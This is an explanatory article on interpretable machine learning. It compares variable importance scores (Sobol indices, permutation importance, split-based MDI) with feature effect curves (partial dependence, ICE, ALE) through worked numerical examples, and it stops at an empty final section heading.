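# Variable importance measures and feature effect curves in interpretable machine learning

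## Two ways to summarise a fitted model: importance scores and effect curves

Interpretable machine learning is the study of how prediction models turn their inputs into predictions. Many accurate models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, have no short formula that a person could read, so researchers summarise them instead. Two kinds of summary are common. A variable importance measure gives each input one number for how much it matters. A feature effect curve plots how the model's predictions change as one input changes. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the field's roots to the linear regressions of Gauss and Legendre in the early nineteenth century. They count the importance measure built into random forests, which average many decision trees, among the field's milestones, and they date the present surge of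 research to about 2015.

Predicting daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., illustrates the basic terms. *Data and Models*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, uses 728 days of records from the rental company Capital Bikeshare. Each day is one row of data, and the columns are eight features: the season, whether the day is a holiday, whether it is a working day, the weather situation, temperature, humidity, wind speed, and the number of rentals two days before. The target is the number of rentals that day.

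A fitted model f is a function that takes the eight feature values and returns a predicted count. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, call only this function the "model" and call the algorithm that finds it the "learner". A loss measures how far the predictions are from the observed targets, and for a count like this one it is usually squared error, the squared difference between the two. Flexible models can follow their training data so closely that they predict new cases badly, which is called overfitting. Molnar therefore fitted four models to two thirds of the days and measured their error on the remaining third. The two models that are hardest to interpret had the lowest typical error (the square root of the average squared error), with 852 rentals for a support vector machine and 881 for a random forest, compared with 948 for linear regression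 and 1,056 for a single decision tree.

*Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation* (Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues, 2019) uses "effect" to mean the direction and size of the change in a prediction when a feature changes. An effect curve for temperature, for example, might rise steeply up to 25 degrees and then fall. An importance score reduces this to a single number, which an analyst can compare with the scores for humidity and season, but it loses the direction and shape of the effect. Temperature gets the same score whether the model adds or subtracts 100 rentals per degree.

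Eight effect curves, by contrast, do not give a ranking until someone decides whether a steep stretch that covers a few days matters more than a gentle slope that covers all of them. One natural way to decide is to compute the variance of each curve over the data, and much of the relationship between effect curves and importance scores depends on this step.

Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation concerns a single prediction, such as the one for a particular Saturday in July, and a global one concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that averaging local explanations often produces a global one. For example, an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for one row changes as one feature varies. The average of these curves is the partial dependence (PD) curve. The importance scores discussed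 below are global.

Importance scores and effect curves both describe the fitted model f, which may be a poor guide to the world. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, borrow an example from the literature on causation. A regression of scurvy on citrus consumption alone would suggest that citrus prevents the disease, but boiled citrus juice did not protect sailors, because boiling degrades the vitamin C that prevents scurvy. A high importance score for citrus would still correctly describe that regression, which omits vitamin C.

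### What distinguishes one score from another

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 explanation methods share a single idea: take a feature away and measure what changes. The methods differ in how they take it away, in which behaviour of the model they watch, and in how they sum up the changes. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, arrive at a similar scheme, in which the summing-up becomes a question of how far interactions count. (One old family fits this picture badly. Split-based scores add up how much each feature's splits improved a decision tree during fitting, and they remove nothing.)

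An importance score can measure a feature's effect on the model's output or on its error. The difference is clearest in an overfitted model. Suppose that rentals depend only on temperature, but the model adds to its temperature effect an equally strong response to a column of random numbers. Each feature then accounts for half of the variance in the predictions, yet fixing the random column at its average value would reduce the test error. Scores based on output suit an analyst who wants to know what drives the model, and scores based on error suit one who wants to know which features help to predict rentals.

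The model f requires a value in every column, so an analyst has to define what it means to remove a feature. Permutation importance keeps the model fixed and shuffles the temperature column, so that each day receives some other day's temperature. An analyst can also average the prediction over many possible temperatures, or delete the column and fit a new model. Refitting changes the model under study, and the new model can recover some of temperature's contribution from the season and from the rental count two days before, which has a correlation of 0.60 with temperature in Molnar's data.

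Importance scores also differ in how they treat interactions. If higher temperatures raise predicted rentals on dry days but have no effect on wet ones, part of the effect of temperature belongs to temperature and weather jointly. A score for temperature can leave out that joint part, include all of it, or include a share of it, which Fumagalli and colleagues call pure, full and partial effects respectively. Stating the difference exactly requires a way to separate the joint parts of f from the rest.

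### Main effects, interactions and the variance of the output

Wassily Hoeffding published such a separation in 1948. Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, proved a decomposition theorem of this kind and used it to estimate how sensitive a model's output is to groups of its inputs. It applies in its simple form when the features are independent, meaning that the values of some features carry no information about the values of the others. For three features it reads

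f(X) = f₀ + f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + f₃(X₃) + f₁₂(X₁, X₂) + f₁₃(X₁, X₃) + f₂₃(X₂, X₃) + f₁₂₃(X₁, X₂, X₃).

The constant f₀ is the average prediction. The terms with one feature are main effects, and the terms with two or more are interactions. With E for an average over the distribution of the data, the terms follow one after another:

- f₀ = E[f(X)]
- fⱼ(xⱼ) = E[f(X) | Xⱼ = xⱼ] − f₀
- fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) = E[f(X) | Xⱼ = xⱼ, Xₖ = xₖ] − fⱼ(xⱼ) − fₖ(xₖ) − f₀

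Each higher-order term is also a conditional average minus every lower-order term that uses only its features. The number of terms doubles with each added feature, so a model with the eight bicycle features has 256 terms. A main effect is an effect curve because it gives the average prediction at each value of one feature, shifted to have mean zero.

The decomposition is useful for measuring importance because the variances of its main effects and interactions add up to Var(f). Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, defines the terms by requiring that each one except the constant average to zero over any one of its own features, with the other features held fixed. Of any two different terms, at least one involves a feature that the other lacks, so averaging their product over that feature gives zero. The terms are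 therefore uncorrelated, which is why their variances add.

Two indices per feature come out of this sum. The first-order index is

Sⱼ = Var(E[f(X) | Xⱼ]),

which with independent features is the variance of the main effect fⱼ. The total index is

Tⱼ = E[Var(f(X) | all features but Xⱼ)],

which with independent features is the variance of the main effect plus the variance of every interaction that involves Xⱼ. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) credits the total index to Homma and Saltelli, who introduced it in 1996. Sobol′ divides both indices by Var(f) to get fractions between 0 and 1. Zhu and Apley leave them undivided, and so do the formulas above.

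The conditional averages in these definitions have a plain meaning. Imagine someone who tries to guess the model's output and learns the feature values one at a time. Sⱼ is the average drop in variance if Xⱼ comes first. Tⱼ is the variance that remains if Xⱼ comes last, with all the other features already known. Sobol′ also proves a formula that turns the total index into something an analyst can simulate:

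Tⱼ = ½ · E[(f(X) − f(X′))²],

where X′ is the same row as X with a fresh, independent draw in place of Xⱼ. Redraw one feature, record how far the prediction moves, square, average, halve. The half appears because two independent draws from one distribution differ, in mean square, by twice its variance.

Tⱼ is therefore never smaller than Sⱼ. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) gives the standard interpretation: when the two indices are close, the feature has no interactions; when the gap is large, the interactions are strong; and when the total index is low, one can fix the feature at a default value. Sobol′ shows that if one fixes a group of features at a random point, the resulting error, as a fraction of Var(f), is less than three times the group's normalised total index with a probability of at least one half.

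Fumagalli and colleagues call Sⱼ a pure effect and Tⱼ a full effect. Their example is f = X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₁X₂ + X₁X₂X₃, where the features are independent and standard normal (mean 0, variance 1). The pure effect of X₁ counts only the term X₁. The full effect also counts X₁X₂ and X₁X₂X₃ at full weight. The partial effect is intermediate and counts them at one half and one third, the equal shares that a Shapley value assigns. All five terms have variance 1, so S₁ = 1 and T₁ = 3.

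### Model A: two answers to one question

In that example X₁ has a main effect as well as interactions, so both indices at least register it. They can disagree much more sharply. Model A is the function

f = X₁ + 2·X₂·X₃

with three independent standard normal features. Its average is 0, because E[X₂·X₃] = E[X₂]·E[X₃] = 0. The main effect of X₁ is X₁ itself. For X₂, fix a value x₂ and average over the rest: the result is 0 + 2·x₂·E[X₃] = 0, whatever x₂ is. The main effect of X₂ is therefore zero everywhere, and by symmetry so is that of X₃. The only term left is the interaction f₂₃ = 2·X₂·X₃, with variance 4·E[X₂²]·E[X₃²] = 4. Together with the variance of X₁ that makes Var(f) = 1 + 4 = 5.

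| Feature | Main effect | First-order index Sⱼ | Total index Tⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| X₃ | 0 | 0 | 4 |

X₁ is the only feature that matters according to the first-order index, but it is the least important according to the total index, which gives X₂ and X₃ each four times its score. Both rankings are correct. Knowing X₂ alone does not change the expected output, but when only X₁ and X₃ are known, the output still has an average variance of 4, which knowing X₂ would remove.

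The averaged curve for X₂ is flat, although the individual curves are steep. In a row where X₃ = 1.5, the prediction rises by 3 for each unit increase in X₂, and in a row where X₃ = −1.5, it falls by 3.

The first-order indices sum to 1, less than the variance of 5, because they leave out the interaction. The total indices sum to 9 because they count it twice, once for each feature involved. Zhu and Apley state that, in general, when features are independent, the first-order indices sum to at most Var(f) and the total indices to at least Var(f), with equality when the model has no interactions.

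Interactions do not always change a ranking. Sobol′ works through a product of eight factors, one per feature, in which two features vary strongly and six weakly. The normalised first-order indices are 0.329 for each strong feature and 0.021 for each weak one. The total indices are about 0.50 and 0.04, and the order is the same because each feature has a main effect in proportion to its interactions. Sobol′ warns against ranking by first-order indices when their normalised sum is much less than 1. The sum is 0.78 in the product example and 0.2 in Model A. He illustrates the problem with a model whose inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements. Each element's index may be small while their joint index is large, because the output depends mostly on compounds that contain both elements.

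Fitted models can show the same pattern. Fumagalli and colleagues trained XGBoost, a boosted decision tree model, on California house price data. Median income had almost no main effect but a strong full effect, mostly through interactions with latitude and longitude, so an analyst who ranked features by first-order scores alone would have put income near the bottom.

In the same experiment, latitude and longitude received a negative pairwise term, which the arithmetic in this section cannot explain because a variance cannot be negative. The term can fall below zero because the two features depend on each other. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* that when features are dependent, the conditional averages above no longer isolate pure interactions and the terms no longer stay uncorrelated.

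## Permutation importance and split-based importance

Permutation importance and split-based importance are the two most common scores in software, and both come from research on decision trees. Permutation importance works for any model, but split-based importance requires trees.

A decision tree sorts rows with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the temperature is below 15 degrees. For each row, it predicts the average outcome, or the most common class, among the training rows in the same final group, or leaf. Each tree in a random forest grows on its own sample of the training rows, drawn with replacement, so some rows appear several times and about 37 percent are left out. The rows left out, called out-of-bag rows, can serve as the tree's test data.

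### Breiman's procedure for random forests

Breiman, in *Random Forests* (2001), used these out-of-bag rows to measure importance in a forest that predicts classes:

1. Grow a tree and collect its out-of-bag rows.
2. Shuffle the values of one feature among those rows, and leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the altered rows down the tree and save the class it predicts for each.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every feature, and the whole sequence for every tree.
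5. For each feature, let the trees vote on the class of each row that was out-of-bag for them, and count the errors.
6. Report the percentage by which this error rate exceeds the out-of-bag error rate with all features intact.

One of Breiman's examples predicts whether a member of the US Congress is a Republican or a Democrat from votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the values of the fourth vote tripled the error. A random forest that used only this vote had a test error of 4.3 percent, about the same as with all 16.

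In a second example, on diabetes, the scores were a less reliable guide to which features the forest needed. Feature 2 scored by far the highest, followed by features 8 and 6. Breiman then grew new forests on a few features at a time. Feature 2 alone gave an error of 29.7 percent, compared with 23.1 percent for all features. Adding feature 8 reduced the error only to 29.4 percent, while adding the lower-ranked feature 6 reduced it to 26.4 percent. Breiman attributed this to feature 8 carrying some of the same information as feature 2. If two features were identical, the trees would split on each about equally often, so shuffling either one would increase the error by the same amount, even though the second adds no information to the first.

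*Variable Importance Plots* (Greenwell and Boehmke, 2020) describes a variant that computes the rise in error separately for each tree and averages the rises. By default, the R package randomForest also divides this average by its standard error. A drawback, noted in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* (Scornet, 2020), is that the scaled score depends on the number of trees, which the analyst picks arbitrarily. With four times as many trees, the standard error roughly halves and every score roughly doubles, though the forest's predictions barely change.

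### The version for any model

Other kinds of model have no out-of-bag rows, so the analyst chooses a dataset and applies the shuffling to the model as a whole. *Permutation feature importance*, in the user guide of the Python library scikit-learn, describes the steps. The analyst computes the model's performance on the intact data, then shuffles one column and recomputes the performance several times. The importance is the original performance minus the average performance after shuffling. If a loss is used instead of a performance score, the subtraction is reversed.

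A small example shows the arithmetic. The model is f = 2·X₁ + X₂, and the data have five rows.

| Row | X₁ | X₂ | Outcome | Prediction | Squared error | X₁ shuffled | New prediction | New squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 13 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 13 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 9 |

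The squared errors add up to 4 before the shuffle and to 44 after it, so the mean squared error rises from 0.8 to 8.8 and X₁ scores 8.0. With X₁ back in order and X₂ shuffled into 5, 3, 1, 4, 2, the mean squared error is 2.8, so X₂ scores 2.0.

### Model reliance: the quantity behind the shuffle

A different shuffle would have given different scores, so it helps to know what they are estimates of. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define that target quantity and call it model reliance. Take two independent rows, a and b. Keep the outcome and the other features of row b, but replace its X₁ with the value from row a. The expected loss on such a hybrid row is e_switch, and the expected loss on an intact row is e_orig. Model reliance is the ratio

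MR = e_switch / e_orig.

A value of 2 means the loss doubles when X₁ carries no information about the outcome, and a value of 1 means the loss stays the same. Values can fall below 1, for example when a model treats X₁ and the outcome as positively correlated although the true correlation is negative. Fisher and colleagues also allow importance to be defined as the difference e_switch − e_orig, and most of their results carry over.

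To estimate e_switch, they give every row the X₁ value of every other row in turn and average the loss over all pairs. The five rows above make 20 hybrid rows for each feature.

| Score | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| One shuffle, difference | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| All pairs, difference | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| All pairs, ratio | 26.0 | 7.25 |

The single shuffle of X₁ was evidently mild, since reversing the column would have given a score of 32. The average over all 120 possible shuffles is only 16, because a random shuffle of five rows leaves each row with its own value one time in five. Fisher and colleagues leave out those unchanged rows, which makes their estimate of e_switch unbiased. Leaving them out makes a negligible difference except in small datasets. The average of 16 also matches a formula in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019). For a linear model fitted by least squares,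 as this one is, the average score is twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, or 2·2²·2.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of rows, and the 728 days of bicycle data would need 529,256 predictions per feature. Another estimate from the same paper splits the data in half and swaps the X₁ values between the halves. It needs only one prediction per row and is also unbiased.

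For a single model, the ratio and the difference always rank features alike, because every feature's e_switch is compared with the same e_orig. They can disagree when an analyst compares models or datasets. If the prediction errors in the example were twice as large, the baseline loss would be 3.2 instead of 0.8. The all-pairs difference for X₁ would still be 20, but its ratio would fall from 26 to 7.25. A ratio has no units, so it is convenient for comparing outcomes on different scales, but it shrinks when the outcome is noisy and becomes very large when a model fits almost perfectly.

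### Choices that change the score

When a model overfits, its feature importances can differ between training data and new data. *Feature Importance*, a chapter from an earlier edition of Molnar's textbook, describes a support vector machine trained on 200 rows with 50 features of random numbers. Many of the features looked important on the training data, but on new data their ratios were close to 1, the value for no reliance. Both results describe the model correctly, since it had learned to use the random columns to reproduce its training outcomes. An analyst who wants to know which features help to predict new cases needs held-out data. Fisher and colleagues show, however, that training data can be enough if the class of candidate models is simple enough relative to the sample, because the estimation error then stays small for every model in the class.

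Importance scores also depend on the loss. The scikit-learn guide computes them for a linear model of diabetes progression that explains 35.6% of the outcome's variance on validation data (R² = 0.356). Shuffling a blood measurement labelled s5 lowers R² by 0.204, body mass index by 0.176, blood pressure by 0.088 and sex by 0.056. Mean squared error must give the same order, because R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by a constant. Mean absolute percentage error has no such link to R². It keeps the order of the first three features, but sex drops off the list because its score is no longer two standard deviations above zero.

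Disagreements can be larger when one class is rare. Suppose that 1 percent of patients have a disease and the model never gives anyone a probability above one half. Shuffling a feature may make these probabilities much worse without raising any of them above one half. Accuracy would not change, so the feature would score zero, but a loss that uses the probabilities would increase.

The number of shuffles needed depends on the size of the dataset. With five rows, one is far too few. If the shuffle of X₂ had produced 1, 5, 3, 2, 4, X₂ would have scored 8.4, above the 8.0 for X₁, even though the all-pairs score of X₁ is four times that of X₂. Averaging over repeated shuffles reduces this noise, and the spread of the repeats indicates how much is left. The spread covers only the randomness of the shuffling, not the variation that would come from new data or a newly fitted model.

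Analysts can also shuffle several columns together, using the same reordering for each. Fisher and colleagues' definition of model reliance covers such groups, since their X₁ may stand for several features. Sometimes shuffling columns together is the only sensible option. For example, if a model stores the season as four yes-or-no columns, shuffling one alone creates days that belong to two seasons or none.

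Group scores are not sums of individual scores. Suppose the outcome is f plus independent noise, where f = X₁ + 2·X₂·X₃ as in Model A. Shuffling X₂ alone, X₃ alone, or the two together raises the expected squared error by 8 in each case. Shuffling either factor already removes everything the product contributes to accuracy, so shuffling the other as well does not increase the error further.

### Software defaults

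Packages have different defaults, so two analysts can report very different importance values for the same model. scikit-learn's *permutation_importance* uses the model's own default score, which is accuracy for classifiers and R² for regression models. The release notes for scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (June 2026) list no change to this function. In R, Greenwell and Boehmke's package vip shuffles only once by default, according to R Documentation's *Permutation-based variable importance*. Version 0.9.0 of the iml package used five shuffles and reported the ratio of the error after shuffling to the original error, according to RDocumentation's *FeatureImp*. The page *feature_importance* documents a fork of a third R package, ingredients. By default, the fork reports the loss after shuffling without subtracting the original loss.

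| Function | Loss or score | Shuffles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, permutation_importance | The model's default score | 5 | Difference |
| vip, vi_permute | User chooses | 1 | Difference |
| iml 0.9.0, FeatureImp | User chooses | 5 | Ratio |
| ingredients (fork), feature_importance | Root mean squared error | 10 | Loss after shuffling |

The single shuffle in vip is the only difference likely to affect a ranking by itself, mainly in small datasets. The other differences change the scale. The scikit-learn function shuffles one column at a time, whereas the ingredients fork accepts groups of columns. Later versions of iml also accept groups, according to R Documentation's *FeatureImp*.

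### Split-based importance

Split-based importance needs no shuffling, because it uses figures that the algorithm computes anyway while it grows a tree. The standard algorithm, CART (classification and regression trees), starts with all training rows in one group. It tries every feature and every cut point, keeps the split that most reduces the squared error around the group averages, and then treats each of the two new groups in the same way. Scornet writes the importance of feature Xⱼ in one tree as

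MDI(Xⱼ) = Σ p(A) · [Var(A) − q_L · Var(A_L) − q_R · Var(A_R)].

The sum runs over every group A that the tree splits on Xⱼ. p(A) is the fraction of all training rows in A, Var is the variance of the outcome within a group, and q_L and q_R are the shares of A's rows that go left and right. A forest's score is the average of its trees' scores. MDI stands for mean decrease in impurity, and "impurity" is a general term for how mixed the outcomes in a group are. In classification, a common choice is the Gini impurity, the probability that two random draws from the group belong to different classes.

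The five rows above can also train a tree. Their outcomes have a variance of 10.8. The best first split separates rows 1 and 2 from rows 3, 4 and 5 by their X₁ values and reduces the squared error by 8.17 (a cut between rows 3 and 4 would do equally well). The next split, again on X₁, separates row 3 from rows 4 and 5 and contributes 1.63. X₁ now has a score of 9.8, and the remaining error is 1.0. The reductions and the remaining error add up to the original variance, and Scornet proves that this holds for every tree:

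variance of the outcome = sum of all split-based scores + training error.

Divided by the variance, the scores therefore add up to the tree's R² on its training data.

### The bias towards features with many split points

If the small tree keeps growing, it will separate row 1 from row 2 and row 4 from row 5, removing the last 1.0 of error. Either feature can make these splits, and so could a column of random numbers, because any feature that differs between two rows can separate them. A split that fits noise adds to the score just as one that reflects a real pattern does, and because no split increases the training error, a useless feature's score can only go up. Greenwell and Boehmke fitted a boosted tree model to simulated data in which five of the ten features had no influence on the outcome, and those five still received 2.6 percent of the total score.

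Strobl and colleagues showed in 2007 that split-based scores favour features with many possible split points. In the bicycle data, a holiday is either true or false, which allows one split. Humidity could take a different value on each of the roughly 485 training days, which allows up to 484. If neither feature were related to rentals, the holiday split would still reduce the training error slightly by chance, but the best humidity split would usually reduce it more. CART would therefore split on humidity more often and add more to its score each time. An unordered category with ten levels has a similar advantage, with 511 possible splits. In scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, a forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic* gives a large split-based score to a column of random numbers.

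Deep trees make the bias worse, because small groups offer many chances to fit noise. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, by Li and colleagues (2019), proves a bound on the expected bias for irrelevant features that shows this effect of depth. Similarly, Scornet shows that when each leaf holds one row, the importance scores add up to the variance of the true pattern plus the variance of the noise, and therefore warns against ever taking importance scores from fully grown trees. Yet fully grown trees are a common default. A reviewer of Li and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS (2019) noted that scikit-learn sets no depth limit for random forests but limits gradient boosting trees to a depth of three.

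Most corrections avoid using the same rows both to choose a split and to measure its benefit. Zhou and Hooker recompute the error reductions on a separate test set. Li and colleagues rewrite the formula to use each tree's out-of-bag rows. Their score, MDI-oob, matched or beat the best existing methods at picking out relevant features in simulated and genomic data. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020) identifies what the out-of-bag corrections have in common. The R package party takes the more radical approach of changing how the trees grow. It uses a statistical test to choose the feature and only then looks for a cut point, which removes the advantage of features with many possible cut points.

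Sources disagree on whether permutation importance avoids this bias. The scikit-learn guide states that it does, but Hooker and Mentch report that Strobl and colleagues also found a preference for features with many categories in the out-of-bag permutation scores of CART forests. A split that fits noise does not improve predictions on held-out rows. However, a forest that splits too readily on a feature depends on it too much, and permutation importance measures that dependence.

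### What split-based scores estimate

For a long time nobody had established what population quantity split-based importance estimates in an ordinary random forest. Scornet identified it for additive models, in which the outcome is a sum of separate functions of each feature plus noise. The result requires independent features and trees that stop at a fixed depth, with many rows in each leaf. If that depth is large enough, each feature's score comes arbitrarily close to the variance of its main effect as the sample grows. Because additive models have no interactions, this variance is both the first-order index and the total index. For a linear model whose features are uniform between 0 and 1, it is the squared coefficient divided by 12. Permutation importance estimates the same quantity up to a factor of 2, so in this setting the two scores rank features alike in large samples.

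The result does not hold when features interact. For example, if two features are uniform between 0 and 1 and the outcome is 4·X₁·X₂ plus noise, neither feature matters more than the other. A tree may split first on X₁ at one half, and then split both groups on X₂ at one half. By Scornet's formulas, X₁ scores 0.25 and X₂ scores 0.3125. A tree that starts with X₂ ends with the same four groups, but the scores are swapped. The two features score equally only on average over many trees, some starting with X₁ and others with X₂.

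Model A is a harder case. With unlimited data, a split on X₂ or X₃ alone would not reduce the error, because the average of 2·X₂·X₃ is zero on both sides of any cut. A split on X₁ always reduces the error slightly. CART would therefore split only on X₁, and X₂ and X₃ would score zero, although their total indices are four times that of X₁. Random forests partly avoid this problem because they consider only a random subset of the features at each split. When X₁ is not in the subset, the tree has to split on X₂ or X₃, and after a split on one, a split on the other usually reduces the error.

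A 2013 theorem by Louppe and colleagues covers the extreme version of this strategy, in which every tree picks its features completely at random and grows fully on unlimited data with categorical features. As *Context-dependent feature analysis with random forests* (2016) restates it, a feature then scores zero only if it is irrelevant to the outcome, whatever else is known. The theorem uses an information-based measure of impurity, and Louppe's thesis, *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), extends it to variance. Model A fits these conditions if each feature is a fair coin flip between −1 and 1 instead of a normal variable. X₁ then scores 1. The interaction's variance of 4 goes to whichever of X₂ and X₃ a tree uses second. Each comes second half the time, so they score 2 each, halfway between their first-order and total indices.

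## Effect curves and the importance scores computed from them

Another family of importance scores measures how far an effect curve is from flat. The score depends on how the curve averages over the other features.

Six rows of data and the model f = X₁·X₂ are enough to show the differences. In these rows X₂ tends to be large when X₁ is large.

| Row | X₁ | X₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
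| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 24 |

### Partial dependence and individual curves

Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence (PD) curve in 2001. Its height at x is the average prediction when the feature equals x in every row:

PDⱼ(x) = E[f(x, X₋ⱼ)],

where X₋ⱼ stands for all features except Xⱼ. The average runs over the full distribution of X₋ⱼ, whatever the value of x. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, give the usual algorithm:

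1. Copy the training data and set the feature to x in every row.
2. Run the model on the altered copy.
3. Average the predictions.
4. Repeat for other values of x and plot the averages.

With X₁ set to 1, the six predictions are 0, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 4, and their average is 2. With X₁ set to 2, the average is 4. The PD curve for X₁ is the straight line 2x. Each point on the curve needs one prediction per row, so for large datasets Greenwell and colleagues suggest computing the curve at a few quantiles of the feature, such as its deciles, instead of at every value.

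Skipping step 3 leaves a separate curve for each row. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) named them individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. In the example, each row's curve is a line whose slope is that row's X₂. The slopes are 0, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 4, and their average, 2, is the slope of the PD curve.

If a feature has no interactions, its ICE curves are parallel. This can be hard to see when the curves start at different heights, so Goldstein and colleagues also subtract from each curve its value at one fixed point, usually the feature's minimum or maximum. A third version plots the slope of each curve. The slopes coincide if the feature has no interactions and spread out where it interacts with other features.

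Goldstein and colleagues applied these plots to a random forest that predicts house prices in areas of Boston. The PD curve for the average age of the homes was almost flat, with perhaps a slight decline. The ICE curves were also roughly flat up to about age 60, but above that some rose and others fell. Colouring the curves by the average number of rooms showed that predicted prices tended to rise with age where homes were large and fall where they were small.

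### The curve of conditional averages

Another way to draw an effect curve is to average the predictions for only the rows where the feature is close to x. This estimates E[f(X) | Xⱼ = x]. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, calls the result an M plot, short for marginal plot, and warns that some software uses "marginal plot" to mean a PD plot.

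In the example, the average prediction is 1 for rows 1 and 2 and 19.5 for rows 5 and 6. The curve therefore rises by 18.5 as the average X₁ goes from 1.5 to 5.5, while the PD curve rises by 8 over the same range. Most of the extra increase is due to X₂, which is also higher in the last two rows.

A feature that the model ignores can have a steep conditional curve. Suppose that f = X₁ and that X₁ and X₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. The conditional curve for X₂ is then the line 0.9x, whereas its PD curve is flat. Apley compares this to omitted variable bias in regression, in which a feature's estimated effect includes the effects of correlated features that the analyst left out.

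In one of Apley's examples, 200 points lie close to the line X₂ = X₁ and the outcome is X₁ + X₂². A decision tree fitted to these data had nearly the same conditional curve for both features, because each curve combined the true linear effect of X₁ with the true quadratic effect of X₂.

The first-order index Sⱼ has the same limitation because it is the variance of the conditional curve. When features are dependent, Sⱼ no longer measures the feature's own effect. The unused X₂ above has an index of 0.81. For the linear model β₁·X₁ + β₂·X₂ with standard normal features and correlation ρ, Zhu and Apley derive S₁ = (β₁ + ρβ₂)². With coefficients of 1 and −1 and a correlation of 0.9, S₁ is only 0.01 because the two effects almost cancel.

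### Accumulated local effects

PD keeps the effects of correlated features apart, but it needs predictions for rows such as X₁ = 1 with X₂ = 4, which are unlike anything in the data. Apley proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both problems, and a journal version written with Jingyu Zhu followed in 2020. An ALE curve averages changes in the prediction instead of predictions. For a smooth model, its formula is

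ALEⱼ(x) = ∫ E[∂f(X)/∂Xⱼ | Xⱼ = z] dz − constant,

where the integral runs from the feature's smallest value to x. At each point z, the formula averages the model's slope over the rows found near z, and then it adds up these average slopes from left to right. The constant gives the curve an average height of zero.

The estimate uses small differences instead of slopes, so it also works for decision trees, which have no useful slopes:

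1. Divide the feature's range into K intervals with about the same number of rows in each. For X₁, three intervals with edges at 0, 2, 4 and 6 contain two rows each. In practice K is much larger.
2. For each row, make two predictions, one with the feature at the lower edge of the row's own interval and one with it at the upper edge. Keep the other features as they are, and subtract.
3. Average the differences in each interval.
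4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Subtract the average height of the curve over the data.

| Row | X₂ | Interval for X₁ | Prediction at lower edge | Prediction at upper edge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 to 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 to 4 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 to 6 | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 to 6 | 16 | 24 | 8 |

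The average differences are 1, 4 and 7, so the accumulated curve has heights 0, 1, 5 and 12 at the four edges. To centre the curve, Apley's estimator gives each row the height at the upper edge of its interval and subtracts the average of these heights, (1 + 5 + 12)/3 = 6. The centred heights are −6, −5, −1 and 6.

Each difference compares two predictions for the same row, which removes the influence of correlated features. In Apley's model X₁ + X₂², for example, the term X₂² is the same in both predictions and cancels. The ALE curve therefore recovers an additive effect (one that involves no interaction with other features) exactly, up to a constant, even if the features are correlated. PD has the same property in theory, but the conditional curve does not.

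When features both interact and depend on each other, PD and ALE give different curves. In the example, the PD curve has heights of 0, 4, 8 and 12 at the four edges, while the ALE curve has heights of 0, 1, 5 and 12. The ALE curve rises slowly at first because rows with a small X₁ also have a small X₂, and changing X₁ makes little difference to the prediction for those rows.

Apley derives both curves exactly for f = X₁·X₂, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. The PD curve for X₁ is flat, whereas the ALE curve is ρ(x² − 1), which is U-shaped if the correlation is positive. Apley does not claim that either is the correct main effect. The PD curve averages over all combinations of X₁ and X₂, including rare ones, while the ALE curve describes how the prediction changes where the data lie. Apley advises looking at the interaction before interpreting either curve.

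With independent features, the PD, conditional and ALE curves are identical up to a constant, and the variance of each is the first-order index.

ALE also takes less computation than PD. An ALE curve takes two predictions per row, regardless of the number of intervals, while a PD curve takes one per row for every point. With 50 points per feature, PD takes 25 times as many predictions as ALE for a single feature and 625 times as many for a pair. ALE requires the feature's values to be ordered, so for unordered categories, Zhu and Apley choose an order in which neighbouring categories have similar values on the other features.

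### Scores that measure how far a curve is from flat

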